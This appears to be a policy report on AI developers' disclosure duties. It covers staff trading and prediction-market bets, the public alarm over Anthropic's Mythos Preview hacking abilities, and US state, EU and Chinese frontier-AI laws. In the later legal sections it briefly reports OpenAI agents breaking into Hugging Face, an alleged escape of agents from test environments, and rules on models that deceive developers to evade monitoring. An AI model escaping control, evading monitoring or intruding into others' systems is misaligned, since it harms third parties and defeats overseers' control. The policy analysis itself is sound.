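AI developers' trading policies should therefore bar everyone who knows about an important launch, delay or test result from trading in any company it might affect, including suppliers, investors, customers and rivals. OpenAI's decision to cancel GPT-6.1 Astra, for example, could have mattered to Microsoft's shareholders before *The Wall Street Journal* reported it. The policies should also cover affiliates. DeepSeek grew out of the Chinese hedge fund High-Flyer, and a hedge fund could profit by betting against Nvidia before its affiliate published, whether or not High-Flyer ever did so.

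Prediction markets give staff another way to profit from confidential information, because users can bet on when a company will release a model or which company will have the best one. In February 2026, OpenAI dismissed an employee for using confidential information on such markets. A US derivatives rule modelled on Rule 10b-5 can apply to this kind of trading on markets under US derivatives jurisdiction, but many bets are small and some platforms let users trade under a pseudonym, so an employer's own ban is the more practical safeguard.

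Some employees can also cause the event they are betting on. A contract that pays $1 if OpenAI announces AGI by a certain date might cost 5 cents, in which case a winning $10,000 bet would return $200,000. Someone who drafts the launch page or briefs the press might be able to win that bet with one loosely worded sentence. Developers should ban staff and contractors from betting on anything the company might do or say, even if they have no confidential information when they bet.

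## Public alarm and the attention of governments

Anthropic's security staff could judge Claude Mythos Preview by examining the software flaws it had found, but almost nobody else could. Most people heard about the model from headlines, social media posts or politicians, and these tended to leave out the qualifications. So an accurate technical claim can cause more fear than the evidence warrants, even if nobody lies.

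### How the claims about Mythos changed as they spread

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced that Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws. Five weeks later, Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) described the company's warning as being about "tens of thousands of bugs". A reader would only notice that the number had grown, though the two figures may count different things.

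Reports about a model's abilities can also leave out important conditions. According to Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic's New AI* (2026), Anthropic said the model could exploit flaws in every major operating system and browser "when directed by a user to do so". The Washington think tank CSIS wrote in *Beyond Autonomous Attacks* that the model had done this "autonomously". Both can be true, because a person can choose the target and leave the model to do the rest. But someone who reads only the second description may think the model attacks computers on its own initiative.

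Governments then reacted, and their reaction also made news. On the day of the announcement, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, chair of the US central bank, met the heads of several of the largest American banks to make sure the banks were protecting their systems. Bloomberg's headline called this an urgent summons, though its article adds that many of the executives were already in Washington for another meeting. Claims Journal's *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say* (2026) quotes an interview in which Kevin Hassett, the White House economic adviser, made the same point.

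Hassett also said Anthropic had agreed to hold the model back "until our officials have figured everything out". Anthropic had described holding it back as its own decision, which depended on developing better safeguards.

The Treasury secretary has called banks to a meeting, and people who can't evaluate a browser exploit may reasonably take this as further evidence of danger. But Anthropic had discussed the model with US officials before announcing it, so the officials may have been relying largely on the company's account. A dozen headlines and a Treasury meeting can all be based on one developer's tests. The UK's AI Security Institute provided separate evidence by testing the model itself. In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, it called the model "a step up over previous frontier models".

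The Bank of Canada met with the country's major banks on 10 April, and the Bank of England planned a similar meeting. By early May, the White House was considering rules for releasing new models. Security specialists were calmer, and some thought the wider reaction was overblown, according to Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic's Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026).

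The meetings with banks still seem justified. They took a few hours of executives' time, and trouble at any of the banks in the Treasury meeting could have spread through the financial system.

### DeepSeek R1 on Bluesky

In *Group dynamics of engagement with AI topics on Bluesky*, Bradley Huynh, Moyi Tian and Nancy Rodríguez of the University of Colorado Boulder studied how attention to an AI release spreads on Bluesky, a social network similar to X. They found 17 groups of users through "starter packs", lists of accounts that users recommend to newcomers. Six groups were AI-related communities and eleven were academic disciplines, with between 277 and 3,535 accounts each. The researchers mapped who followed whom, then searched posts from January and February 2025 for "DeepSeek".

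They adapted a model of how diseases spread. Users become "infected" when they post about DeepSeek and recover after 24 hours without another such post. They may start because accounts they follow are discussing it or because they heard about it elsewhere. For a user who hasn't started yet,

rate of starting = *β* × (number of followed accounts now posting about it) + *μ*.

Here *β* measures how easily the topic passes along each connection, and *μ* measures the response to outside news. To estimate *μ* for 27 January, when Nvidia's shares crashed, the researchers looked at how often users began posting although nobody they followed had done so. They compared this with a quiet period. They then calculated how well the topic could spread within each group:

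*R*₀ = (*β*/*γ*) × *λ*,

where *γ* is the rate at which people stop posting and *λ* is a measure of how strongly the group's network of followers can amplify a topic. If *R*₀ is above 1, a discussion can initially grow by itself. If it is below 1, the discussion dies out unless outside news keeps it going.

| Group | Share who posted about DeepSeek | Response to outside news, compared with a quiet period | *R*₀ at the peak |
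|---|---|---|---|
| Activists for AI | 19.8% | 112 times | 1.81 |
| Computer science | 9.7% | 78 times | 1.46 |
| General AI interest | 21.1% | 52 times | 1.43 |
| Sociology and anthropology | 2.7% | 505 times | 1.40 |
| AI research | 10.7% | 19 times | 1.37 |
| Political science | 4.0% | 110 times | 1.28 |
| Engineering | 7.3% | 116 times | 1.27 |
| Public health | 3.2% | 147 times | 1.21 |
| Activists against AI | 16.0% | 110 times | 1.08 |
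| Economics | 5.1% | 342 times | 1.03 |
| Genetics | 2.0% | 76 times | 0.74 |

A strong response to the news didn't reliably lead to strong spread within a group. Activists for and against AI responded almost equally to the news, but discussion among the supporters grew for longer and peaked a day and a half later. The largest multiple, 505 for sociologists and anthropologists, mostly reflects how rarely they had mentioned DeepSeek before. Only about 67 of the 2,486 posted about it.

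DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January, and the groups closest to AI posted slightly more soon afterwards. Groups further from the subject stayed largely quiet until 27 January, when the market crash and the app's success made the news. Most of these groups seem to have reacted to the consequences of the release rather than to the model.

There is too little data on the other six groups to support conclusions. Physicists, plant scientists and marine biologists didn't mention DeepSeek in the quiet period, so there is no baseline for them, and only about four marine biologists ever posted about it. Fewer than 15 users posted more than once in each of the other three groups, which were artists who use AI, artists who reject it and medical clinicians.

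The results for the larger groups are also uncertain. The study gives no error ranges, and starter packs favour prominent accounts. In the general AI group, the model overestimated the number of participants by a factor of 2.4. The study also counts mentions of DeepSeek whether the writer was frightened, delighted or joking, so it can't show how much of the attention was alarm.

### What polls can show

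The Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, polled 2,140 US adults between 24 and 28 September 2026. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% held this view, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans, while only 8% thought AI was developing too slowly. About eight in ten thought it very or extremely important that the government keep AI under human control, and nearly as many wanted it to protect workers. When asked which party would handle AI better, 39% trusted neither.

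The interviews took place three weeks after OpenAI's president welcomed reporters to the "AGI era", but a single poll can't show whether the announcement affected opinion, because it doesn't measure what people thought before. Polls taken before and after might also miss an effect. If each had a margin of error of 2.9 points, the margin on the change between them would be about 4.1 points (√(2.9² + 2.9²)), so a three-point shift could easily go unnoticed.

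People also worry about different things. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) quotes a truck driver in Minnesota whose main fear, that self-driving trucks will take his job, has little to do with Mythos Preview or Astra.

The investor Gavin Baker blamed Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, for turning the public against AI. Amodei replied that the cause was mainly "a crisis of trust", and that AI companies, including his own, hadn't yet delivered the benefits they had promised (Kahn, 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'*). Either explanation could be partly right. A pollster could test Baker's by showing Amodei's warnings to a random half of respondents and comparing their answers with those of the other half.

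### Whether the danger was a sales pitch

The developer Simon Willison wrote of Mythos Preview that calling a model too dangerous to release is "a great way to build buzz", although he expected Anthropic's caution to be justified. The Decoder recalls that some researchers had called OpenAI's similar decision about GPT-2 a publicity stunt. Anthropic stood to earn money from Mythos Preview, since it planned to charge its partners once their free credits ran out, and Axios reported that companies and governments were clamouring for access.

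But Anthropic also gave up sales by keeping the model from most customers. And the motive for a claim doesn't show whether it is true. A roofer who profits from repairs may still be right that the roof leaks.

In June, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence. Anthropic had claimed a leap both in finding flaws and in exploiting them (turning a known flaw into a working attack). Epoch AI assessed the two skills separately.

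It found a real jump in models' ability to exploit security flaws. It combined about fifteen cybersecurity tests, mostly of exploitation, into one index and compared each model with the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months), and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months). Some sceptics had thought the two models were equal because they relied on results from an earlier, weaker version of Mythos Preview or from tests too easy to separate the models.

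Anthropic's own results support this. The Decoder reports that in a test using flaws in the Firefox browser, the company's earlier Claude Opus 4.6 built working attacks twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview built 181.

Epoch AI couldn't tell how much better Mythos Preview was at finding flaws on a fixed budget. Across 21 notable organisations, the number of serious flaws recorded in May was 262% above the 2025 baseline. But Anthropic was also giving partners free credits to search for flaws, and if their searching increased by as much, they might have found just as many with an older model. In curl, one of the most heavily checked programs in the world, Mythos Preview had found only one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

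Epoch AI thought the model's practical advantage might be that it raised fewer false alarms and judged severity better. The later open-source results give some reason to doubt this. Curl's maintainers rejected most of the reports they assessed, and Claude rated far more flaws as serious than maintainers did.

Anthropic's warning had a real basis. Epoch AI concluded that the model's abilities "aren't just 'hype'" and that making them widely available would force everyone to repair software much faster. Critics have a better case when they object to what Anthropic emphasized. "Thousands of flaws" was the more memorable claim, but the evidence for a leap was stronger for exploiting flaws than for finding them, and Anthropic should have put that first.

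### How releases redirected policy

President Trump had mostly left AI developers alone before Mythos Preview. He was due to sign an order on frontier models on 21 May but postponed the signing, saying he disliked "certain aspects". He had reportedly heard objections from technology leaders, including David Sacks, his AI adviser until March (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*).

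Trump signed a narrower version, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), on 2 June. In its opening lines he still refuses to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation", but the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) called the order "a marked change" from his hands-off approach. He gave officials until 1 August to design a voluntary scheme. A developer in the scheme could let the government examine a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners got it, according to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*.

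Officials had already gone further before the scheme existed. On 12 June they ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign users of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which led the company to cut off all users. Later that month, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small group of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. OpenAI could in theory have refused, but the government had just forced a competitor to take its best models offline.

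The restrictions drew several objections. Sacks warned that the country would abandon its pro-innovation strategy "at our peril". Mark Pincus, who has invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic, supported clear regulation but said it was hard to build with "a moving target" (Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026)). The Democratic congressman Josh Gottheimer saw "far too much confusion" in the vetting process, according to Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation* (2026). Pincus and Gottheimer had a good point, because a developer can't prepare for a review if it doesn't know which test results would lead officials to restrict its model.

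Other governments had to react to Washington as well as to the models. Kahn reports that Britain began assessing, partly because of the Fable 5 order, what it would lose if denied American frontier models. Just Security reports that European officials had already asked why a private American company was making decisions that affected their national security. It also notes that the Trump administration reportedly opposed Anthropic's plan to give about 70 more organisations access to Mythos Preview.

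Washington had much less control over Kimi K3 because Moonshot is a Chinese company. The clearest official response was the hacking assessment that American and British government testers published four days before Moonshot released the weights. US politicians also accused Chinese developers of illicit distillation (training a model on the outputs of a stronger one). China's government called the accusation "groundless", O'Brien reports. Anthropic had made the same accusation against Moonshot and two other companies in February, before K3 came out.

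*Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) argued that open-weight models had already made American restrictions pointless. It appeared in late June, after the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes countries (the US, UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) warned that AI was speeding up attacks. Three days later, Axios reported that Chinese systems had already caught up with the best American models on cybersecurity in two evaluations. But in July, government testers found K3 still far behind the leading US models at exploiting flaws. Uren's argument was premature in June but became much stronger in December, when the UK institute found that Kimi K3.1 Pro roughly matched Mythos 5.

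At Astra's launch in September, Greg Brockman cited a voluntary US review but declined to explain the process, so the public couldn't tell what officials had tested or whether they had asked for changes.

An official action that seems to respond to a model's release may have another cause. The Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk in March, before the company announced Mythos. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) nevertheless mentions the Pentagon's ban on Mythos as an example of the scrutiny that its capabilities prompted.

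### Calls to slow down and the charge of regulatory capture

The heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all called for some form of regulation by July 2026. Later that month, more than 1,200 AI workers from those companies and Meta asked the US government to help build a plan for slowing AI development (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). In September, Anthropic's Dario Amodei argued in the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* that commercial competition could make serious harm more likely, and he proposed a three-part plan for regulation. According to Karpf (2026, *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*), Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman responded favourably.

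Sacks had been accusing Anthropic of bad faith since before Mythos Preview. The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"* quotes a post in which he described "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture is when an industry gets rules that serve its own interests. Sacks's theory is that Anthropic frightens the government into adopting rules that start-ups and open-source developers can't afford to follow. In August, he said an AI regulator would be "a DMV for AI", a reference to the offices where Americans queue for driving licences, and would hold the US back while China carried on.

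Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark called the original accusation "perplexing". Amodei replied in August that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow frontier companies and help smaller competitors. Many of the rules it has supported exempt companies below a certain revenue or training budget, or apply only to the most capable models. Kahn adds that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite its food-safety rules.

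Sacks is right that Anthropic has an interest in the rules. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) points out that large developers already have the lawyers, security teams and government contacts that a certification process requires. Amodei's exemptions protect small start-ups, but not a challenger that has just grown past the threshold and must meet the same requirements as Anthropic with a fraction of its staff. Karpf notes that Anthropic was leading the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei called for everyone to slow down.

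The danger may still be real. Karpf thinks Amodei's warnings should be taken seriously, but concludes that the country should stop entrusting him with so much power. That seems a better response than Sacks's. If a company has an interest in the rules, somebody else should write them, and legislators can read a proposal to check whether it favours large developers.

In September, Sacks told Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down on their own. He argued that if they wanted to avoid superintelligence, they could simply agree not to build it (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). He opposed an exemption from competition law that would let them "form a cartel", and preferred to rely on product liability, under which companies pay for the harm their products cause.

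This argument has some force, since either company could delay its next model tomorrow. But a company that slows down alone may lose customers to one that doesn't, and competitors who agree to hold back products could break competition law. Sacks thinks they don't need an exemption from that law, but if he is wrong, the companies bear the legal risk. Product liability also works badly for the worst cases, because a company can't pay more than it owns.

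Sacks told CBS News the same month that "this is becoming a panic" (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*). Even if he was right, developers would still have a duty to warn people about real dangers, but they would have to do it more carefully.

### When to warn people, and how

A warning is worthwhile if the harm it prevents is greater than the trouble it causes. Suppose, with invented figures, that attacks using a new model would cost companies $1 billion, that companies could prevent 30% of the damage if they were warned, and that the precautions would cost $15 million. If *p* is the chance that the attacks come, the warning saves *p* × $300 million on average, so it is worth giving when *p* is above 5%. So a developer often has a duty to warn about something that probably won't happen.

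False alarms raise that threshold. If each one leads a fifth of the people still listening to ignore later warnings, only about half are listening after three (0.8³ ≈ 0.51). The next warning then prevents about half as much damage, so the chance of an attack has to be nearly 10% to justify the same precautions. Fear can also do harm. A public warning that hackers may soon break into banks could lead worried customers to withdraw their savings.

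For this reason, a developer should **brief the affected defenders and officials first**. Anthropic did this reasonably well with Mythos Preview, and Bessent and Powell had good reason to speak to the banks privately. But news of the meeting leaked within three days, and a secret meeting sounds more alarming than an announced one. Developers and officials should plan to publish a short statement soon after any private briefing. The developer should also give an outside evaluator access to the model, so that officials don't have to rely only on the developer's account.

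**Warnings should cover likelihood as well as severity.** Anthropic warned that the fallout from the spread of Mythos-level abilities could be severe. To act on that warning, a hospital also needs to know how likely the fallout is and how soon it could come. Just Security reports that attackers have historically exploited only 5–6% of discovered flaws, which would have put "thousands of flaws" in proportion. That share may rise, because Mythos Preview is much better than its predecessors at building attacks. A developer can give a rough range for the likelihood, explain its basis and revise it later.

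A warning should also tell people what they can do. OpenAI's August notice about Astra gave companies a reason to install overdue updates. A general statement that AI is becoming dangerous gives a truck driver in Minnesota nothing to do except worry. But voters can pressure their representatives, so a developer can reasonably address the public if it names the policy it wants. Governments need warnings early because they act slowly. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares political institutions to Tolkien's Treebeard, a talking tree who takes a full day to say hello.

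When developers warn the public about a model, the warning should **disclose their commercial interests**. For Anthropic, two sentences would have been enough: "We sell this model and are preparing to sell shares. Some of the rules we support could make it harder for others to compete with us." Critics would have pointed out these interests anyway, and disclosing them would have let readers take them into account when judging the evidence.

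**Corrections should be as prominent as the claims they correct.** Six days after launching Astra, OpenAI added to the system card that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings". Recording the change in a dated public log, as OpenAI did, is good practice, but few people who saw the launch coverage will have opened the log. A developer that corrects a claim in the first line of an announcement should put the correction in the same place and send it to the reporters who attended the briefing.

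Rob Wiblin, a podcast host, published a video about Mythos Preview days after its announcement. In *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*, he later answered the charge that he had been too alarmist, putting himself at "50/50". In June, Anthropic could similarly have added a note to its April announcement saying that the evidence for a leap was strong for exploiting flaws but still unclear for finding them.

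## Which duties are legally binding

Most of what developers should do to warn the public, correct claims and give defenders a head start is voluntary. The main laws, passed by three American states and the European Union, mainly require developers to publish safety rules, report test results and tell officials about serious incidents. The US has no comparable federal statute, and the review scheme in President Trump's June order is voluntary.

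California's SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026. It was the first law of its kind in the country, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). New York and Illinois copied much of it, and their laws take effect on 1 January 2027.

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and a negotiated amendment in March 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that the amendment cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. The bill that legislators passed in 2025 also barred large developers from releasing models that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the amended text has no such ban.

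The EU's rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. Amendments to the AI Act came into force on 27 July 2026 (Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*). They delay some deadlines, mostly for "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring. For model developers, the main change is that the EU's AI Office alone now oversees any system a company builds on its own model (CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*).

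All four laws rely on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The three states define a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, regardless of its capabilities. The EU presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the states' threshold, poses "systemic risk".

| | California | New York | Illinois | EU |
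|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Over 10²⁶ | Over 10²⁶ | Over 10²⁶ | Over 10²⁵ |
| Revenue that brings heavier duties | Over $500 million | Over $500 million | Over $500 million | No revenue test |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | "Without undue delay" |
| Yearly outside audit | No | No | From 2028 | No |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

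A company with a turnover of €20 billion could owe the EU €600 million in fines, while a $1 million fine would hardly affect its decision to launch a product.

### Before release

Under SB 53, a large developer must publish a safety framework and follow it. The text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), lists ten subjects the framework must cover, including capability thresholds, safeguards, the security of unreleased weights and the risks of using a model inside the company. The developer decides the content. OpenAI, for example, can decide what counts as a Critical model and what precautions such a model requires, but it breaks the law if it then ignores its own rule. It can also change the rule if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

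Large developers must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months. A risk is catastrophic if a model could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) defend this approach in *Trust but Verify*. Companies have most of the expertise, so they design their own precautions and disclose the evidence, and public bodies check it. So far California has relied more on disclosure than on checking, because SB 53 gives officials documents but no power to inspect a model. The state is trying to increase the supply of outside auditors. On 9 September, Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills, one of which creates a registry of AI auditors by 2029, according to Xinhua's *California enacts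 new AI auditing laws* (2026). Nine days later he ordered state agencies to develop AI safety regulations, Kuang (2026) reports in *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*.

New York and Illinois will add a filing requirement. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* bars a large developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state until it files a statement naming its major owners and contacts. The penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day. The requirement resembles business registration more than licensing, because nobody evaluates the model before accepting the form.

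The EU's AI Act requires a developer to notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the 10²⁵ threshold for training compute, or of learning that it will. The developer must also test the model, including with simulated attacks, and reduce the systemic risks it finds. Developers that sign the EU's code of practice also send the AI Office a report on the model's risks by the time they release it. The code is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't sign has to show in some other way that it complies with the Act.

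### At release

Every developer above the states' compute threshold, whatever its revenue, must publish a transparency report. The report must give the model's release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions, and a way to contact the company. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments and the role outside evaluators played. A system card with the same information meets the requirement.

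California law lets developers publish the report "before, or concurrently with" the model. If they publish both at the same time, outsiders have no time to read the report and object before the release.

Under SB 53, a developer deploys a model when it makes the model available to a third party for use, modification or copying, which includes publishing the weights. Sending the model to a body such as the UK's AI Security Institute purely for evaluation doesn't count. Anthropic's limited release of Mythos Preview probably did count, even though the public couldn't use the model, because its Glasswing partners used it to search their own software.

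In the EU, developers must also prepare technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Open-weight developers with a suitably free licence are exempt from the first two duties unless the model poses systemic risk, so the exemption does not cover most near-frontier open models.

### After release

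The state laws require developers to report only a narrow set of incidents. Developers must report catastrophic harm, and death or injury from stolen weights or loss of control. They must also report a model that deceives them to evade monitoring, but only if the deception occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and materially raises catastrophic risk.

Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 without triggering any duty under SB 53. On 21 August OpenAI, which had opposed the law, asked California to extend it to dangerous conduct by models still in training or evaluation. The proposal would cover a model that could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. This change is sensible because a break-in at a company that hosts other people's models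 is a useful warning, and officials should hear about it even if nobody is hurt and the damage is less than a billion dollars.

Under the EU's code, a developer has two days to report serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm to health, property or the environment. The Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can also order them to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

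Illinois is the only one of the three states to require an outside audit. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires yearly audits from 2028 by an auditor with no financial interest in the developer. The auditor checks whether the developer has met the Act's requirements on frameworks, reports and public statements, and the developer must publish a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days. A developer with a weak framework can pass, because the auditor checks whether it did what the law and its framework require. The auditor would still catch a developer that quietly skipped its own tests.

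### Chinese rules

Chinese law regulates public services more closely than models. The Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023, apply to anyone who offers such a service to the public in mainland China, but not to companies that develop a model without offering it to the public there. If the service could influence public opinion or mobilise people, its provider must carry out a security assessment and file details of its algorithms with the authorities. In practice, chatbot companies register with the Cyberspace Administration, China's internet regulator, before they launch.

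A Chinese standards committee described the assessment in a technical document published in February 2024. The company needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. Its model must refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions it should refuse, and no more than 5% of a sample it should answer. Most of the 31 risks on the committee's list concern content, such as political speech, discrimination or breaches of privacy, so a model could pass even if it were very good at breaking into computers.

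The Interim Measures don't mention publishing weights. Moonshot would have needed to register its public Kimi service in China, but the Measures don't require separate approval for the K3 download. A company that builds a public chatbot in China on downloaded weights has to register its own service. Other Chinese laws on cybersecurity and data still apply to developers, but the committee vote that DeepSeek requires on open weights is its own internal rule.

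### Three developers under the same laws

Three hypothetical developers all make their models available in New York, California and the EU. One of them, a large US company, also has a flagship model above the two states' compute threshold. The figures are invented.

| | Large US company | Foreign company | Start-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product | Small hosted model | Near-frontier open weights | Hosted model |
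| Annual revenue | $20 billion | $700 million | $80 million |
| Training operations | 2 × 10²⁵ | 5 × 10²⁵ | 2 × 10²⁶ |
| Transparency report under state law | Not for this model | No | Yes, the basic version |
| Safety framework under state law | Yes, for its larger models | No | No |
| EU duties on systemic risk | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The **large US company** counts as a large frontier developer because of its flagship, so it must keep a framework and send California its summaries whatever it releases next. It doesn't owe a transparency report for the small model, because that duty applies to each model separately and the small one falls below the threshold. SB 53's whistleblower protection is broader and covers employees responsible for handling serious safety risks who report a catastrophic danger from any of the company's general-purpose models, including the small one.

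Whether the small model is over the threshold could depend on how the company made it. If the company modified the flagship, the computing used to train the flagship counts towards the small model's total, which probably puts it over the threshold. If the company trained a new model on the flagship's answers, SB 53 doesn't clearly count the computing that went into the flagship. Developers could therefore have different legal duties for two models with similar abilities.

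The **foreign company** falls outside all three state laws. If it had used four times as much computing power, it would be a large frontier developer, and New York's law would apply to its model if somebody deployed or ran it in the state. But the attorney general might struggle to collect a fine from a company with no US office or assets. The EU would require the company to appoint a representative in Europe, evaluate the model and report serious incidents. The EU also has more leverage than New York because it can restrict the company's hosted service.

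The **start-up** has trained the largest model but has the lightest state duties of any developer above the threshold. It must publish the basic report, disclose critical incidents and make no false statements about catastrophic risk. California and New York reserve their civil penalties for large developers, so the start-up would break the law by hiding an incident but would owe no fine under either Act. Revenue is a poor measure of what a company can afford, because investors can fund a huge training run years before customers pay for it.

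### What training compute misses

DeepSeek's R1 shows how far a capable model can fall below these thresholds. Engineers estimate training compute by multiplying six by the number of parameters in use at a time and by the number of training tokens. V3, the base for R1, uses 37 billion parameters per token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens:

6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴.

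That is a third of the EU threshold and a thirtieth of the American one, and the further training that produced R1 was small by comparison. R1 would have triggered none of the state duties even if the laws had been in force.

Better training data and methods will keep reducing the computing needed to train a strong model. The threshold also covers only training, so it leaves out the repeated attempts that users can afford to make with a cheap model.

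California's legislators wanted to avoid "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier", but they acknowledged in the same Act that these companies' models might later pose catastrophic risks and require new legislation. From 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to change the Act's definitions.

Compute still has advantages as a first test. A developer can calculate it before training starts, and outsiders can often estimate it. Nobody knows a model's abilities until it exists, and experts may disagree about them even then. The EU considers both, which is better than relying on either alone. The Commission can designate a model trained with fewer than 10²⁵ operations as posing systemic risk if its capabilities or reach justify it. The American states could adopt the same power for near-frontier models, with published criteria so that a small developer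 can tell in advance whether it might be designated.

### False statements about safety

SB 53 forbids a developer above the compute threshold to make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. It also forbids large developers to misstate whether they follow their frameworks. New York and Illinois have the same bans. All three laws exempt good-faith statements that were reasonable in the circumstances.

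A company would clearly break this rule if it announced that its model couldn't help anyone make a biological weapon while holding test results that showed it could. Anthropic's rating of its misalignment risk as "low" is a less clear case, because METR agreed with the rating despite finding the evidence inadequate. The rule doesn't cover claims about office work, even exaggerated ones.

Broader laws can cover statements that these bans don't. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack and similar incidents. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled the public by promising secure test environments and robust monitoring while it ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped. It also alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during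 testing. The title page cites the state's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, not SB 53. No court has ruled on these claims yet.

Florida is testing a similar argument about an ordinary product. In June, it sued OpenAI and Sam Altman, alleging that they marketed ChatGPT as safe even though it gave dangerous medical advice and helped users plan killings (EPIC's *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026)). The state asked for a temporary injunction in September, when the case was still undecided (Digital Policy Alert's *Florida Attorney General lawsuit against OpenAI and its chief executive officer*).

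### Advertised performance

US consumer law requires an advertiser to have a reasonable basis for a factual claim before making it. If the advertisement refers to tests, the advertiser must have tests that support the claim. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the rule nationally, doesn't have to prove that the advertiser meant to deceive anyone.

In 2025, the FTC applied the rule to Workado, an AI company that had advertised a tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate. According to the FTC, independent testing found the tool 53% accurate on general-purpose writing, because the underlying model worked well only on academic text. Workado settled, and the order, finalized in August 2025, bars it from claiming without reliable evidence that its detection products are effective and requires it to notify customers.

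The case is a useful precedent for benchmark scores. A developer may have scored 98% on one set of texts, but customers who read "98% accurate" will expect roughly that on their own texts. OpenAI took a similar risk with its mismatched ARC-AGI-3 scores for Astra and Sol. The FTC could challenge those scores more easily than an investor could, because it wouldn't have to show recklessness. It would still have to show that reasonable customers took the scores as a like-for-like comparison and that the difference mattered to them.

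### Whether "we have reached AGI" is a factual claim

On its own, Greg Brockman's remark is probably too vague for consumer law to treat as a factual claim. Advertisers don't need evidence for general boasts that nobody can measure, such as "the best coffee in town". Brockman gave no test for AGI, so his remark looks like an opinion.

A regulator's best reply would be that OpenAI's charter defines AGI, and a business customer might assume that the company's president was using that definition. The argument would be much stronger if OpenAI itself made the claim on a sales page. If it wrote "our tests show that Astra is AGI", it would need tests that show this, and Astra's launch scores don't show that it is AGI.

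The bans on false safety statements add little to what a developer owes when it announces AGI. SB 53's ban wouldn't normally apply to "We have reached AGI", because that statement describes an ability. If the developer added that the system "cannot escape our control", the ban would cover that addition because it is a claim about catastrophic risk.

This gives developers an incentive to announce AGI in vague terms, which carries very little risk. If a company defines AGI, sets a pass mark and publishes its results, a regulator can test its claim. Legislators could reduce this incentive by requiring any developer that says it has built AGI to publish its definition and evidence when it makes the claim.

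### What none of these laws requires

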